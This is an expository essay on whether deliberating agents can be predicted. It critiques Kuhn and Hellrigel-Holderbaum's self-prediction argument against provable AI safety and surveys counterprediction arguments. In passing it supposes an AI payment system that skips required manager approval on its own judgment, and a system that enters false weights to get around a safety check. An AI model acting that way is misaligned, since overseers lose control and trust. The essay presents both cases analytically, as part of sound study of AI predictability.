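# Deliberation and the Prediction of Intelligent Agents

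## What deliberation is and what it means to predict an agent

Deliberation is making up one's mind by weighing reasons. Jurors deliberate about whether the accused committed the crime, and chess players about their next move. To predict an agent is to say in advance what it will do, or how likely it is to do something. An agent is anything that chooses between actions, including people, firms and some computer programs. People predict one another all day, usually without difficulty, but philosophers, logicians and game theorists disagree about the limits of predicting an agent that can think. AI safety researchers have joined the debate because they want to know that a powerful system will do no harm before anyone switches it on.

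In *Pessimism about AI Safety*, an April 2023 essay for the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest, Peter Kuhn and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a system able to deliberate has no simple predictor that is certain to be right, because the system could run the predictor on itself and skip its own reasoning. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "deliberate", "predict", "simple" and "certain" mean, and people use all four words loosely.

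### Deliberation

Suppose Ruth owns a small printing shop. On Monday a larger firm offers her 300,000 euros for it and wants an answer by noon on Friday. She needs to work out whether her landlord will renew her lease when it runs out next year. This is a theoretical question, a question about what to believe. Her evidence is his last letter, the flats going up next door and what he did about the bakery's lease. She also needs to decide whether to accept the offer, which is a practical question, a question about what to do. The money and her bad back are reasons to sell, her two employees and her liking for the work are reasons not to, and her conclusion about the lease gives her one more reason to weigh. The agent in this example could equally be software that bargains for a client.

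As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* explains, theoretical reasoning changes what an agent believes and practical reasoning changes what it intends, though neither always does. In the entry's example, someone judges that they should go back to work on a conference paper but reads a mystery novel for another hour. Similarly, a predictor could correctly follow Ruth's reasoning to the conclusion that she ought to sell, and still be wrong about what she does on Friday, because she cannot bring herself to sign. Philosophers also disagree about whether practical reasoning ends in a belief about what one ought to do, an intention, or the action itself. Predicting an agent's conclusion is therefore a separate task from predicting its action, although the two usually go together.

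Deliberation can also change an agent when nothing new reaches it from outside. In *Learning by thinking in natural and artificial minds*, Tania Lombrozo (2024) gives the example that she might know that today is Wednesday and that she should avoid a certain campus car park on Wednesdays, yet not realise that she should avoid it today until she puts the two together. Further thought can also overturn a conclusion. In an experiment she describes, participants judged arguments about reasoning problems without knowing that some were their own from earlier trials, and they correctly rejected their own invalid arguments about two-thirds of the time. Lombrozo finds the same pattern in language models, which solve some problems when they write out the intermediate steps but not when they report only an answer. Ruth could therefore change her mind twice between Monday and Friday without receiving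 a letter or telephone call, and a predictor who tracked only what reached her would miss both changes.

A thermostat set to 19 degrees turns the heating on below 19 and off above, so anyone who knows this rule and the temperature of the room knows what it will do. A calculator does much more work, but the keys pressed determine which operation it performs, and it considers nothing for or against an answer. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish deliberation from what a calculator does because the result of deliberation depends on weighing reasons. A thermostat responds only to temperature, whereas nobody, including Ruth, could list on Monday everything that may come to matter to her by Friday.

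The border is less clear than the examples suggest, since a computer that deliberated would also be carrying out fixed instructions at some level. Psychology doesn't have a sharper definition either. According to the preprint *The Deliberation Taboo*, cognitive scientists who try to characterise deliberation mostly either reduce it to operations that can run automatically or use other terms, such as "executive function" or load on working memory, to restate that it is not automatic. This is a reason for some caution about any argument that rests on the intrinsic nature of deliberation.

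### What "can this agent be predicted?" might mean

Whether Ruth's answer is predictable depends on who is predicting it. The predictor might be an imaginary observer who stands outside Ruth's world, sees all of it and never affects it. It might be the buyer, who is part of her world, learns things at a limited speed and affects her by what he does. Or it might be Ruth herself. Even a trivial decision can be predictable for one of them and not for another. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that an outsider who knew enough about a diner's brain could in principle foresee a choice between pasta and ratatouille. But they say the same knowledge would not help the diner, because working out the choice from brain states would take far more computation than making it.

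Predictors also differ in the information they have. The buyer cannot read Ruth's mind, but he may have a record of her quotes, contracts and refusals over twelve years. A behavioural predictor is fitted to this kind of record of an agent's past situations and actions, without access to its reasoning. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out how much can be inferred from such a record. They assume that the agent always picks the option it expects to turn out best, and that it has learned the true effects of its options in the setting where the record comes from.

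One of their examples is an AI system that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, for patients of five equally common kinds. The record shows how often each treatment occurs with each combination of blood pressure and outcome. Then the setting changes, and every patient takes a second drug that holds blood pressure at one level. The record isn't enough to predict which treatment the system will choose now, because two different inner models of the disease fit it exactly. With one model, the system expects treatment 1 to succeed for four of the five kinds of patient and treatment 0 for only one, so it will choose 1. With the other, it expects treatment 0 to succeed for four kinds and treatment 1 for two, so it will choose 0. More observation in the old setting would not help, because the two models make the same predictions there. The buyer's file on Ruth may have the same gap, since it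 has no record of what she does when somebody offers to buy the whole shop.

Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable in a new situation if the record rules out at least one option, and strongly predictable if it rules out all but one. In the medical example, the record rules out neither treatment. In other cases it may rule out some options, particularly when the new conditions were already common in the old setting. If it rules out the dangerous ones, that is enough for an observer who cares only about safety.

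Another ambiguity is what the predictor has to predict. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the term "target set" for a set of outcomes, and the predictor must say whether the agent's behaviour will stay within it. Their examples range from the outcomes in which humanity does not die out to those in which an AI system does not lie to its operators. Ruth's employees might choose the outcomes in which they can still work in the shop in January. A prediction about a target set is usually coarse, meaning that it concerns some general feature of the agent's behaviour or its results and leaves the exact action open. The standard illustration is AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. A spectator who cannot predict its next move can still expect the move to bring it closer to winning.

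Coarse predictions are often easier than exact ones, but not always. A buyer who knows little about Ruth can safely predict that she will not sell for less than the scrap value of the presses. But if the larger firm means to close the shop, predicting whether the employees will still have it in January is as hard as predicting whether Ruth will sell, because the first depends on the second. The difficulty of a coarse prediction depends on whether choices the agent has not yet made could move the outcome into or out of the target set.

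A predictor can be certain, meaning that it provably never errs in the cases to which it applies, or it can give probabilities. If a friend gives a 90 per cent chance that Ruth will refuse, the forecast isn't wrong just because she accepts. To test it, one would have to check whether about nine in ten of a long run of such forecasts came true. An argument against prediction with certainty may not apply to probabilistic prediction.

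A predictor can be simple because it has a short description length, meaning little code, or because it has a short running time, meaning few steps. A table listing every situation Ruth could ever face, with her answer beside each, would have an enormous description length, but looking up an entry would take almost no time. Conversely, a few dozen lines of code can find the best opening move in chess by playing out every possible game, but no computer would ever finish running them. When Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum require a predictor to be simpler than the agent, they sometimes seem to mean that its procedure is simple and sometimes, as in the dinner example, that it takes little computation.

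A forum post, *more on predicting agents*, uses a toy game to separate similar requirements. An agent acts according to a polynomial, a formula built from powers of a variable, whose highest power is *k*. A predictor watches the agent and fits its own polynomials, with highest power *j*. If *j* is greater than *k*, the predictor can in principle get everything right, but if *j* is smaller, it will usually get some cases wrong, however long it watches. If the game runs in real time, even a predictor with a large enough *j* may lose, because it has to finish calculating before the agent acts.

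Finally, an agent who learns of a prediction may act differently because of it. The buyer's forecast has no influence on Ruth if it stays in a sealed envelope until Friday afternoon. But if he tells her on Wednesday that she is bound to sell, she has his remark to weigh too, and she may refuse out of irritation. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) makes the same point about AI systems that work among other agents, who may adapt once they expect a system to predict them.

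### Why determinism does not settle the matter

Determinism is the thesis that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens afterwards. If it is true, then on Monday morning there is already a fact about what Ruth will say on Friday, and it seems that somebody clever enough could work it out. In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every thing at one instant, and could analyse it all. He wrote that nothing would be uncertain to such an intelligence.

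According to *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility* (2026), Laplace's intelligence needs laws, data and compute, and a real predictor can fall short on any of them. In a chaotic system such as the weather, tiny differences in the starting conditions grow into large ones, so a predictor with very good but imperfect data soon goes wrong, even though each state follows strictly from the one before. A predictor that knows enough can still lack the compute to work out the consequences in time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* says that, for finite predictors inside the world, predictability and determinism are "simply not logically connected at all."

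In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, the philosopher Jenann Ismael (2019) finds a deeper problem with the data. She points out that even in Newton's physics, a list of past events is not enough to fix what happens next, because one can always add another body whose pull changes the result. The list fixes the future only together with the fact that it is complete. A predictor inside the world can collect facts forever without learning that nothing is missing. Relativity makes this worse, because influences that will reach Ruth by Friday may start so far away that no signal from them could have reached the buyer on Monday.

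Prediction also does not require determinism or knowledge of the underlying physics. A casino can forecast its yearly takings rather well without knowing where the ball will land, and could do so just as well if the wheel were truly random. Ruth's oldest friend may correctly predict her Friday decision without knowing any physics. So Ruth may still be predictable, but "her decision has causes" and "this predictor can foresee her decision" are different claims, and neither establishes the other. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept this. They allow that deliberation may be wholly deterministic and deny only that there is a shortcut to its outcome.

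### The four views and what divides them

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum hold that no predictor of a deliberating agent is both simple and certain. A second view, held by Ismael and other philosophers, is that an agent who learns the prediction can defeat it by doing something else, and that extra computing power does not help the predictor. A third view, from the theory of computation, is that no single procedure gives the right verdict on every program, even if many particular programs are easy to predict. A fourth, more hopeful view is that we can foresee much of an agent's behaviour, however intelligent it is, if we know its goals and the limits on what it can do.

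These views differ on four questions, all of which arise for Ruth. Can she know on Monday what she will conclude by Friday? Could anyone reach her conclusion in fewer steps than she needs? If the buyer owns a program that predicts her, could she get hold of it and run it? Is a forecast of 95 per cent good enough for the purpose, or is certainty needed? Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument works only if the first two answers are no and the third is yes. They concede that it does not cover predictors that give only probabilities, though they doubt that anyone has a reliable way to build one for a highly intelligent system.

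## The argument that a deliberating agent has no simple and certain predictor

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum posted their essay on 1 April 2023, three weeks after the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy opened its contest. The organisers asked entrants to address one of two questions (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023). Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum chose the second: if artificial general intelligence (AGI) is developed by 2070, how likely is it that humanity loses control of it and suffers an existential catastrophe? The organisers defined AGI roughly as AI that people can quickly and cheaply train to do nearly all valuable work for about what human workers cost. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum gave no probability, arguing that any estimate would be dubious because we may be unable to foresee what a system more intelligent than us will do.

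They thought the theorem from the theory of computation was too general for their purpose, since people build reliable calculators despite it. They wanted a reason to think that one particular system, if it is intelligent enough, has no predictor, not even one built specially for it.

### How one conclusion can change what an agent will do

The argument starts from the claim that deliberation alters the probabilities of an agent's actions. In an invented example, dealers have made Ruth twenty offers for her biggest press over twelve years, and she has refused nineteen. A behavioural predictor fitted to this record gives a 5 per cent chance that she will accept the next offer. But she received all twenty offers while she assumed she would stay in the building. On Tuesday evening she thinks over what she knows about the landlord and concludes that he will not renew her lease. The press weighs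 nine tonnes, and no other premises she can afford would hold it. If a dealer rings with an offer on Wednesday, the chance that she accepts it is 90 per cent.

Ruth received no new evidence on Tuesday, but she reached a theoretical conclusion about her landlord that changed her practical conclusion about the press. The dealer who relies on the record is badly wrong, even though the record is accurate.

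Ruth's oldest friend does better, because she knows that the question of the lease is open. On Monday she thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Ruth will decide the lease is ending. Her forecast that Ruth will accept an offer on Wednesday is therefore 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.305, or about 30 per cent. This is a sensible forecast for Monday. By Wednesday the right figure is either 90 or 5 per cent, and the friend can't tell which without knowing what Ruth concluded about the landlord.

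An AI system that pays a company's bills might have asked a manager for approval before each of its last 10,000 payments. The target set contains the outcomes in which no money leaves without approval. If the system then works out from invoices already in its files that the manager is stealing, it may judge that it ought to pay the real supplier directly, without approval. The 10,000 approved payments are weak evidence about what it will do next, because it made all of them while it trusted the manager.

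These examples don't show that such conclusions are common. Most of what an agent works out in a day has no effect on anything an observer cares about. The examples also count only against behavioural predictors. A predictor with access to the system's reasoning might notice that the system was comparing invoices and foresee what it would conclude. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum need a further argument to rule out that kind of predictor.

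### The premises

They call it the self-prediction argument. A "safety-prediction algorithm", or safety predictor, is a procedure that determines whether a system's behaviour will stay within the target set. The argument, in slightly simplified wording, is as follows.

1. No intelligent system can predict the results of its deliberation with certainty.
2. If a sufficiently intelligent agent has a safety predictor, the agent can use it to predict with certainty the results of those deliberations that make it more or less likely to act in ways that lead outside the target set.
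3. Therefore a sufficiently intelligent agent has no safety predictor.

The first premise is the self-prediction assumption. They support the second with three more premises.

- 2.1. A predictor for an AI system can be used to predict the results of those deliberations.
- 2.2. A sufficiently intelligent agent can make use of any computational mechanism that is sufficiently simpler than itself.
- 2.3. A safety predictor has to be simpler than the system to which it applies.

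Suppose that the buyer owns a small program that always correctly predicts whether Ruth will sell her shop, and that Ruth is clever enough to run it. She runs it on Monday morning and learns that she will refuse. She now knows her decision four days early, before she has thought about the lease, her back or her employees. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this conflicts with what deliberation is. If Ruth's refusal really depends on how she weighs her reasons, she can't learn of it without weighing them. So the buyer has no such program. The difficulty arises even if Ruth isn't contrary and would cheerfully do whatever the program predicts.

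They use "predict" to mean knowing the result before the deliberation begins. Ruth may well have a hunch on Monday, and it may be right. But they point out that until she has examined the reasons in detail, her first assessment may always turn out to be incomplete or false.

They acknowledge that they cannot derive the self-prediction assumption from anything more basic. They find it intuitively plausible and try to clear up two misunderstandings about it. One is that it conflicts with determinism, which they answer with the example of the diner.

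The other worry is that the assumption seems true only because we have human minds. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say their argument would fail if this were right. They list some features that probably belong to minds in general, such as having goals, being able to model oneself and being able to update beliefs on evidence. Others are probably accidents of human biology, such as thinking mainly in three-dimensional space or keeping motivation apart from higher thought. They put the impossibility of self-prediction in the general group, because their case for it involves only reasons and the weighing of them, which they don't treat as peculiar to humans. They allow that reasons and deliberation might be peculiar to humans after all, but say they are unwilling to bet the future of life on Earth on that. This may be a good reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that the assumption is true.

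### The three ways out

According to the authors, someone who accepts the self-prediction assumption can still keep some kind of prediction by disputing any one of the three supporting premises.

The most important way around the argument is to settle for probabilities. If it is enough to know that a system will very probably harm nobody, then the predictor gives the system only a probable forecast of its own decision. A contradiction would then require a stronger self-prediction assumption, that no intelligent system can predict its deliberation even with high probability. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this stronger version because people make such forecasts all the time. Someone can be fairly confident, without deliberating, that they won't have ice cream for dinner. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that provably safe or provably truthful AI seems impossible, but that their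 argument does not cover predictors that give probabilities. They have separate doubts about those predictors, mainly because nobody can yet prove how large the errors would be.

This is a large concession, because engineers don't usually claim logical certainty about a bridge or an aircraft, and the friend's forecast about the press was useful at 30 per cent. The argument as it stands is directed at people who hope for a proof that a highly intelligent system will never leave the target set.

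Another way to avoid the argument's conclusion is to build the system so that it can't apply its own predictor, either by preventing it from running the predictor or by hiding from it the source code that the predictor takes as input. The paper accepts that the argument would not apply to such a system, but calls the proposal ad hoc, because its authors have no idea how to build an agent that learns flexibly enough to count as generally intelligent yet can never learn this one fairly simple task.

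The last option is a predictor more complex than the system it predicts. The system could then be unable to run it, and there would be no conflict. This would make the system much more expensive to operate, which they don't regard as fatal, but they object that a predictor of that size might be generally intelligent itself, and would then need a predictor of its own, and so on without end. Stopping this regress would require a predictor that is complex but stupid, and they say the existence of such a thing is pure stipulation. The enormous table of Ruth's answers would qualify in principle, since it is as stupid as a predictor can be, but somebody has to fill it in, and the obvious way is to run Ruth through every situation first.

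### Whether the premises support the conclusion

The argument has a valid form. If a safety predictor would let the agent do something, and no agent can do it, then there is no safety predictor. But the argument works only if "the results of its deliberation" means the same in both premises, which is doubtful.

A safety predictor predicts only one feature of the agent's behaviour, whether it stays within the target set. The argument therefore depends on the premise that no intelligent system can foresee *this feature* of its conclusions. The paper makes it plausible only that no intelligent system can foresee *all* its conclusions, and someone can accept that claim while denying the premise.

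| What an intelligent system cannot foresee with certainty | Is it plausible? | Would it rule out a safety predictor? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All of its conclusions | Yes | No |
| Any of its conclusions | Not without exceptions | Yes |
| Whether its conclusions will keep it within the target set | It depends on the system and the target set | Yes |

Suppose a program is planning how to load a lorry. It weighs delivery times, the fragility of the goods and the order of the stops, and neither it nor anyone else knows what plan it will arrive at. Its last step is to reject any plan over 18 tonnes. If the target set is defined as "no plan over 18 tonnes", a very simple predictor is certain to be right, because it only has to check that the last step is there and that nothing can bypass it. The program could run this predictor on itself without trouble. This would establish that its plan will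 not exceed 18 tonnes, but the program would still have all its planning to do.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could answer that a lorry-loading program isn't intelligent in their sense. They could also say that target sets concern outcomes in the world, and that a more capable system might get an overloaded lorry onto the road despite the last step, for instance by entering false weights. This is a fair answer, and it shows that the disagreement is about whether the agent's reasoning can alter what keeps it inside the target set. If the agent can deliberate about everything that could take it outside the set, a verdict on whether it stays inside is also a verdict on those deliberations. If something its reasoning can't alter keeps it inside, the verdict can be certain while the reasoning remains open. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's general remarks about deliberation don't establish which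 of these is true of a given system.

The same gap appears in premise 2.1, in the step from a verdict about the target set to the results of deliberation. Suppose Ruth's employees have a perfect predictor for the target set "the shop is open in January", and its verdict is that the shop will be open. When Ruth runs it, she learns that she won't sell to a firm that means to close the shop. But she still doesn't know whether she will refuse outright, ask for a price that the firm won't pay, or sell half the business to one of her employees, so she has most of her thinking left to do.

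In some cases the predictor's verdict and the result of the agent's deliberation are the same thing. This happens when an AI system is asking itself whether to lie to its operators and the target set contains the outcomes in which it doesn't lie to them. The intuition behind the argument is strongest here, since it is odd that a system could look up the answer to a question it is supposed to be deciding on the merits. Getting from this case to the argument's conclusion would require showing that such a question is really open for every sufficiently intelligent system. But the stated premise is only that a highly intelligent entity's reasons about harmful behaviour "may be complex". That is enough to show that some intelligent systems might have no safety predictor, but not that none of them has one.

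A smaller problem is that premise 2.3 requires a safety predictor to be *simpler* than the agent, while premise 2.2 covers only mechanisms that are *sufficiently simpler*. Suppose we measure simplicity by computing effort, the agent's reasoning takes 1,000 units, and the agent has 600 units to spare for running other programs. A predictor that takes 900 units is simpler than the agent, but the agent can't run it. Requiring predictors to be much simpler than the agent would close this gap, but the argument would then show only that there is no *much* simpler predictor, which is weaker than the intended conclusion.

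It is also unclear how much the argument depends on the agent's use of the predictor. The paper's case against self-prediction rests on the idea that deliberation cannot be cut short. If nobody can cut it short, a simple and certain predictor is impossible whether or not the agent could obtain one. The scene in which Ruth runs the buyer's program would then only illustrate this point, and hiding the program from her would change nothing. If only the agent cannot cut it short, an outsider might have a simple predictor, and it matters a great deal whether the agent can obtain it. The paper's summary, that "complex thought cannot be predicted by simple means", suggests the first reading. In that case nearly the whole argument depends on the claim that there are no shortcuts, for which the paper offers an intuition.

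### Prediction as a more basic problem than alignment

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue, independently of the self-prediction argument, that the "prediction problem" is more fundamental than the alignment problem, the problem of building AI systems whose values match ours, which most discussion of AI safety concerns. Their reason is that nobody can know that a system is aligned without predicting what kinds of outcome it will work towards. An observer may not need to foresee each move, as with AlphaGo, but still has to foresee whether the moves tend towards the target set. They add that describing a system in terms of its values or "utility function" does not avoid the problem, because if the system learns, we would have to find out what values it has learned.

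They apply this to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce answers that people rate highly. They think this method should not change anyone's estimate of the risk from AGI, because it doesn't make a system easier to predict. The developer sees good behaviour in training but, they argue, has no way to know whether it will carry over to new situations. This is the same mistake the dealer made about the press. "No way to know" seems too strong. If the method changes how a system behaves in thousands of varied tests, that is some evidence of how it will behave in the next case, though not a guarantee. By their own account, their argument does not affect this sort of evidence.

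Their thesis is most convincing as a claim about knowledge. A developer might build an aligned system by luck and have no way to tell. Hellrigel-Holderbaum excludes this case by definition in a later contest entry, *Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI*. He doesn't count alignment by chance as a solution, because a solution has to include a well-grounded expectation that the system's behaviour or goal is the intended one. He calls it a "conceptual truth" that finding out whether an agent is aligned means predicting its behaviour, its goal or something of similar importance.

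This doesn't establish that researchers should work on prediction first. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that if developers could reliably specify a system's utility function, they would be close to solving the prediction problem. But they doubt that anyone can reliably specify one for the kinds of systems people now build. So researchers could in principle make progress either by predicting a system's behaviour to check its values or by controlling its values to predict its behaviour.

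### What the authors infer, and what they do not

They use "pessimism about safe AI" to mean the view that deploying a candidate for AGI will always be a gamble. In their unusual sense of "safe", a system that turns out to be harmless was still not safe if nobody knew beforehand that it would be. Little argument is then needed to get from "unpredictable" to "unsafe", and a reader who uses "unsafe" to mean "likely to do harm" could easily credit them with showing more than they have.

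If pessimism is correct, the authors think AI safety research should aim to reduce the risk that anyone builds AGI, rather than to make AGI safe. Researchers would have to find a way to tell dangerous AI research from harmless research, which the authors expect to remain partly a matter of judgement. They mention a theory from the neuroscientist Jeff Hawkins that problem-solving can be separated from motivation, in which case almost all AI research could go ahead with little chance of producing an autonomous agent. They note that the self-prediction argument assumes the opposite, that intelligence is directed at action. Governments would have to suppress the research that looks dangerous. The authors compare this with controlling nuclear weapons and screening orders for synthetic DNA, and suggest that companies selling computing power might screen their customers similarly. They find none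 of the political options appealing, and say a ban would be useless unless all the powerful states agreed to it. They see some hope, though, because people take the threat of rogue AI more readily to heart than the threat of global warming, and smaller accidents may alarm voters and governments before a large one happens.

They also list what does not follow from their argument. They don't claim that alignment is clearly doomed, and they say their argument in its present form should not discourage any AI safety research. They don't call for a worldwide surveillance state to hold back computing. They decline to estimate the chance of catastrophe, though they think their argument raises it. They also acknowledge that the self-prediction argument relies on intuitive assumptions and could be wrong.

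These disclaimers are hard to reconcile with another passage in the paper, which says that the argument, if it remains plausible under scrutiny, is a decisive reason not to use any AI system likely to result in AGI, even without a formal proof. An argument that certainty is unavailable can be decisive only for someone who requires certainty. The paper comes close to requiring it, because it calls for any probabilistic method to have a provable margin of error and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to deploy the system. But this standard is a judgement about how much risk to accept, and nothing in the nature of deliberation supports it.

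### Replies and later versions

The essay attracted little notice. It did not win a prize in the contest, which received 135 submissions according to Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. Hellrigel-Holderbaum, a doctoral candidate at FAU, the university in Erlangen and Nuremberg, has since published on misalignment and misuse of AGI, but the recent publications on his FAU page do not include a journal version of the essay.

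Kuhn tried again with a shorter post, *Taming the Fire of Intelligence*. He blamed the essay's poor reception on its length, its publication on April Fools' Day, and the space it gave to the self-prediction argument, which he called an "intuition-based argument that is inessential to the article's main point". The shorter post leaves that argument out and relies on the theorem about programs in general. Kuhn gives the need for brevity as his reason, and the omission does not refute the argument. But he was one of the two people who devised it, and he soon decided that their main point did not need it.

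In the comments on that post, one reader asked whether the claim was that nobody can guarantee AGI to be safe, or that AGI is guaranteed to be destructive. He considered the first claim "old news" because he and most people in the field had long ago given up on guarantees. Another reader, shminux, objected that "unpredictable" leads to "unsafe" only with a definition of safety that the post didn't supply. Kuhn answered that if we don't know what an AGI system is trying to achieve, it is rational to err on the side of caution. Neither reader disputed that certainty is out of reach, but both complained that little follows from it. This is also the weakest point of the essay.

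Hellrigel-Holderbaum's later entry reaches a similar conclusion without mentioning deliberation. He argues that intelligent action requires a good model of one's surroundings, that more intelligent agents have better models, and that predicting an agent requires capturing the model it acts on. If B is less intelligent than A, B's model is worse and cannot accurately reproduce A's, so B cannot predict A. He notes that this argument resembles an earlier proof by Yampolskiy (2019), a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, who claims that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a system smarter than humans.

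This version rules out predicting even one feature of A's conclusions only if B needs the whole of A's model to do so, and usually B doesn't. A hospital porter knows far less medicine than the surgeon he works with, but he can be quite sure that she will wash her hands before she operates. Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument does make it likely that the exact actions of a much more intelligent agent will often surprise us. It doesn't settle whether those actions will stay within a given target set, and he leaves room for good approximate predictions of the agent's goal.

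## The view that an agent who learns a prediction can defeat it

In Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument, Ruth runs the buyer's program and may willingly do whatever it predicts. An older argument concerns an agent who defies the prediction. Suppose Ruth dislikes the buyer so much that she will do the opposite of whatever he predicts, and he has to tell her his prediction on Thursday. Whether he predicts that she will sell or that she will refuse, he will be wrong, however much he knows about her and however powerful his computer is. Philosophers call an agent or device that behaves this way counterpredictive.

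This conclusion is stronger than Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's because it rules out every predictor, including enormously complex ones, and doesn't rest on an intuition about deliberation. But it covers only agents that learn the prediction and want to falsify it. Much of the debate has been about whether it also covers agents that aren't told the prediction.

### Bob and the prediction machine

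The philosopher Amanda Askell gives a clear version in *Does deliberation limit prediction?* Researchers have a machine that predicts with 99 per cent accuracy what a person will do next. One of their subjects, Bob, is a rebel. If someone gives a probability of 50 per cent or more that he will do something, he doesn't do it, and if someone gives a lower probability, he does. The machine is 99 per cent accurate about Bob too, as long as he doesn't see its predictions. The researchers then have it predict what Bob will do if they show him the prediction.

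Suppose the machine displays the chance that Bob will press a button. Bob presses it if the number is below 50 per cent and leaves it alone otherwise. If the machine displays 90 per cent, the true chance is 0, and if it displays 10 per cent, the true chance is 100 per cent. Numbers near the middle are also wrong, because he never presses the button at 50 per cent and always presses it at 49.

This is a diagonal argument, which proves that a procedure fails on some case by constructing a case that consults the procedure and does the opposite. The name comes from the mathematician Georg Cantor's proof that no list contains every infinite sequence of digits. Given any list, one can write a new sequence that differs from the first entry in its first digit, from the second in its second, and so on down the diagonal, so the new sequence is not on the list. Similarly, Bob's behaviour differs from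 every prediction the machine could show him.

Askell derives the contradiction from three assumptions. "Prediction" is that some process *f* always accurately predicts the outcome of any process. "Rebellion" is that some process *g*, when it receives a prediction of its own behaviour, always does something else. "Co-implementation" is that someone can combine the two, so that *g* acts on what *f* predicts. In the story, *f* is the machine's method and *g* is Bob's way of deciding. If all three assumptions held, the prediction would be both accurate and inaccurate, so at least one is false.

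Without Rebellion, Bob would be unable to act against a prediction that he had seen. People usually accept this kind of conclusion about time travel. A man who goes back to kill his grandfather while his grandfather is still a child must somehow fail, since otherwise the man would never have been born. The conclusion is much harder to accept about Bob, who only has to read a number and decide whether to press a button. Askell thinks it may be defensible if Bob is his own predictor. If, between intending to act and acting, Bob can't help forming an accurate belief about what he will do, he never has a chance to rebel against that belief.

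Dropping Co-implementation would mean that Bob and the machine each work, but never together. For example, the machine might break down or print nonsense whenever the researchers try the experiment. Askell finds this unsatisfactory because there is usually no independent reason why two such processes could never be combined, and because the argument shows that the combination is impossible even if nobody attempts it.

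Askell is therefore willing to give up Prediction, as computer scientists do when they face a similar contradiction about programs. Little is lost, because a method that is right about everything in every situation is a lot to ask for, and without one the machine is still 99 per cent accurate about Bob whenever he can't see the display. She concludes that nobody can always predict free agents who choose deterministically, even with full information about them. She adds that this may not be much of a worry, because the failures occur where the prediction affects the thing being predicted.

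One might object that Bob is irrational, and so a poor example of an agent that deliberates. The decision theorist James Joyce holds that it is always a fallacy to reason from "I am likely to do this" to "I should do this". Askell answers that Bob may enjoy proving people wrong. If he does, a prediction changes what his options are worth to him, and he is not making a mistake when he takes the prediction into account.

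The machine may also fail even when it has enough information to predict what Bob will do. Out of his hearing, it could correctly report to the researchers that he will leave the button alone if he sees 50 per cent or more and press it otherwise. If it can also predict that it will display 90, it can predict that he will leave the button alone. Rummens (2022), in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability*, describes a predictor in this position as having a correct prediction that it can't reveal without making it false. The obvious remedy is to keep the prediction secret, but the classic papers differ on whether that is enough.

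### Popper, MacKay and Scriven

Karl Popper published "Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics" in 1950. According to Ismael, he wanted to play down the novelty of quantum mechanics by showing that classical physics also limits prediction. He started from the fact that a predicting machine is itself a physical system. If it affects the events it is predicting, it must also predict its own behavior. That requires complete and current information about its own state, but recording the information changes the state. This problem arises even if nobody tries to defy the prediction. However, because the problem concerns the machine's information about itself, the argument has little force against a predictor that observes someone else and hardly affects them.

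In "On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice" (1960), Donald MacKay, a British physicist who later worked on the brain, supposed that the brain works like clockwork and that an observer has a complete account of one woman's brain, including what she will choose. Because her beliefs are states of her brain, the account would no longer describe her brain correctly if she saw it and came to believe it. The observer could instead write an account that would become correct if she believed it, but that account would be incorrect if she didn't, so she would not be mistaken to reject it. MacKay concluded that there is no account of her choice that she would be right to believe and wrong to disbelieve, even if she isn't trying to defeat the prediction. The observer may still predict her choice correctly as long as he doesn't tell her the prediction.

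Michael Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argued that a contrary agent can defeat even some predictions that nobody ever reveals. The argument was disputed before it was published. *On an Example of Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1964) consists of comments that a critic read to a meeting of philosophers in Columbus, Ohio, in May 1963.

Scriven points out that someone can learn of a prediction without being told it. When an insurance agent refuses to cover a driver's car because of his terrible record, the driver learns that the agent expects another accident, and may take more care and prove the agent wrong. In another example, a man smirks and tells his friend, "I know what you are going to do about marrying that girl". The friend now knows that there is a prediction but not what it is. If he cares enough about proving the man wrong, he can leave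 the decision to chance. With *n* options, the man then has only one chance in *n* of being right.

A contrary agent may only suspect that somebody has made a prediction. Scriven advises him to work out what it is. He knows, or can infer, what the predictor knows about him, so he can draw the same conclusion and do something else. This is better than choosing at random, since a random choice among *n* options will match the prediction one time in *n*, or half the time if there are two.

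Scriven thinks this changes the significance of the result, because "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not." Psychologists always knew that announcing a prediction might spoil it, but they could keep it secret. If the agent can reproduce whatever the predictor infers, there is no correct inference to keep secret.

His definition of a contrary agent is demanding, because surprising the predictor has to be worth more to the agent than the difference in value between the best and worst options. Suppose that, apart from her feelings about the buyer, selling is worth 40,000 euros more to Ruth than refusing. She meets the definition only if proving the buyer wrong is worth more than 40,000 euros to her. Otherwise she will sell even after he has told her that she will. Few people would give up that much to annoy somebody, but spite isn't the only motive. A poker player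 or a general has good reason to avoid being predictable, because an opponent who foresees the next move will profit from it.

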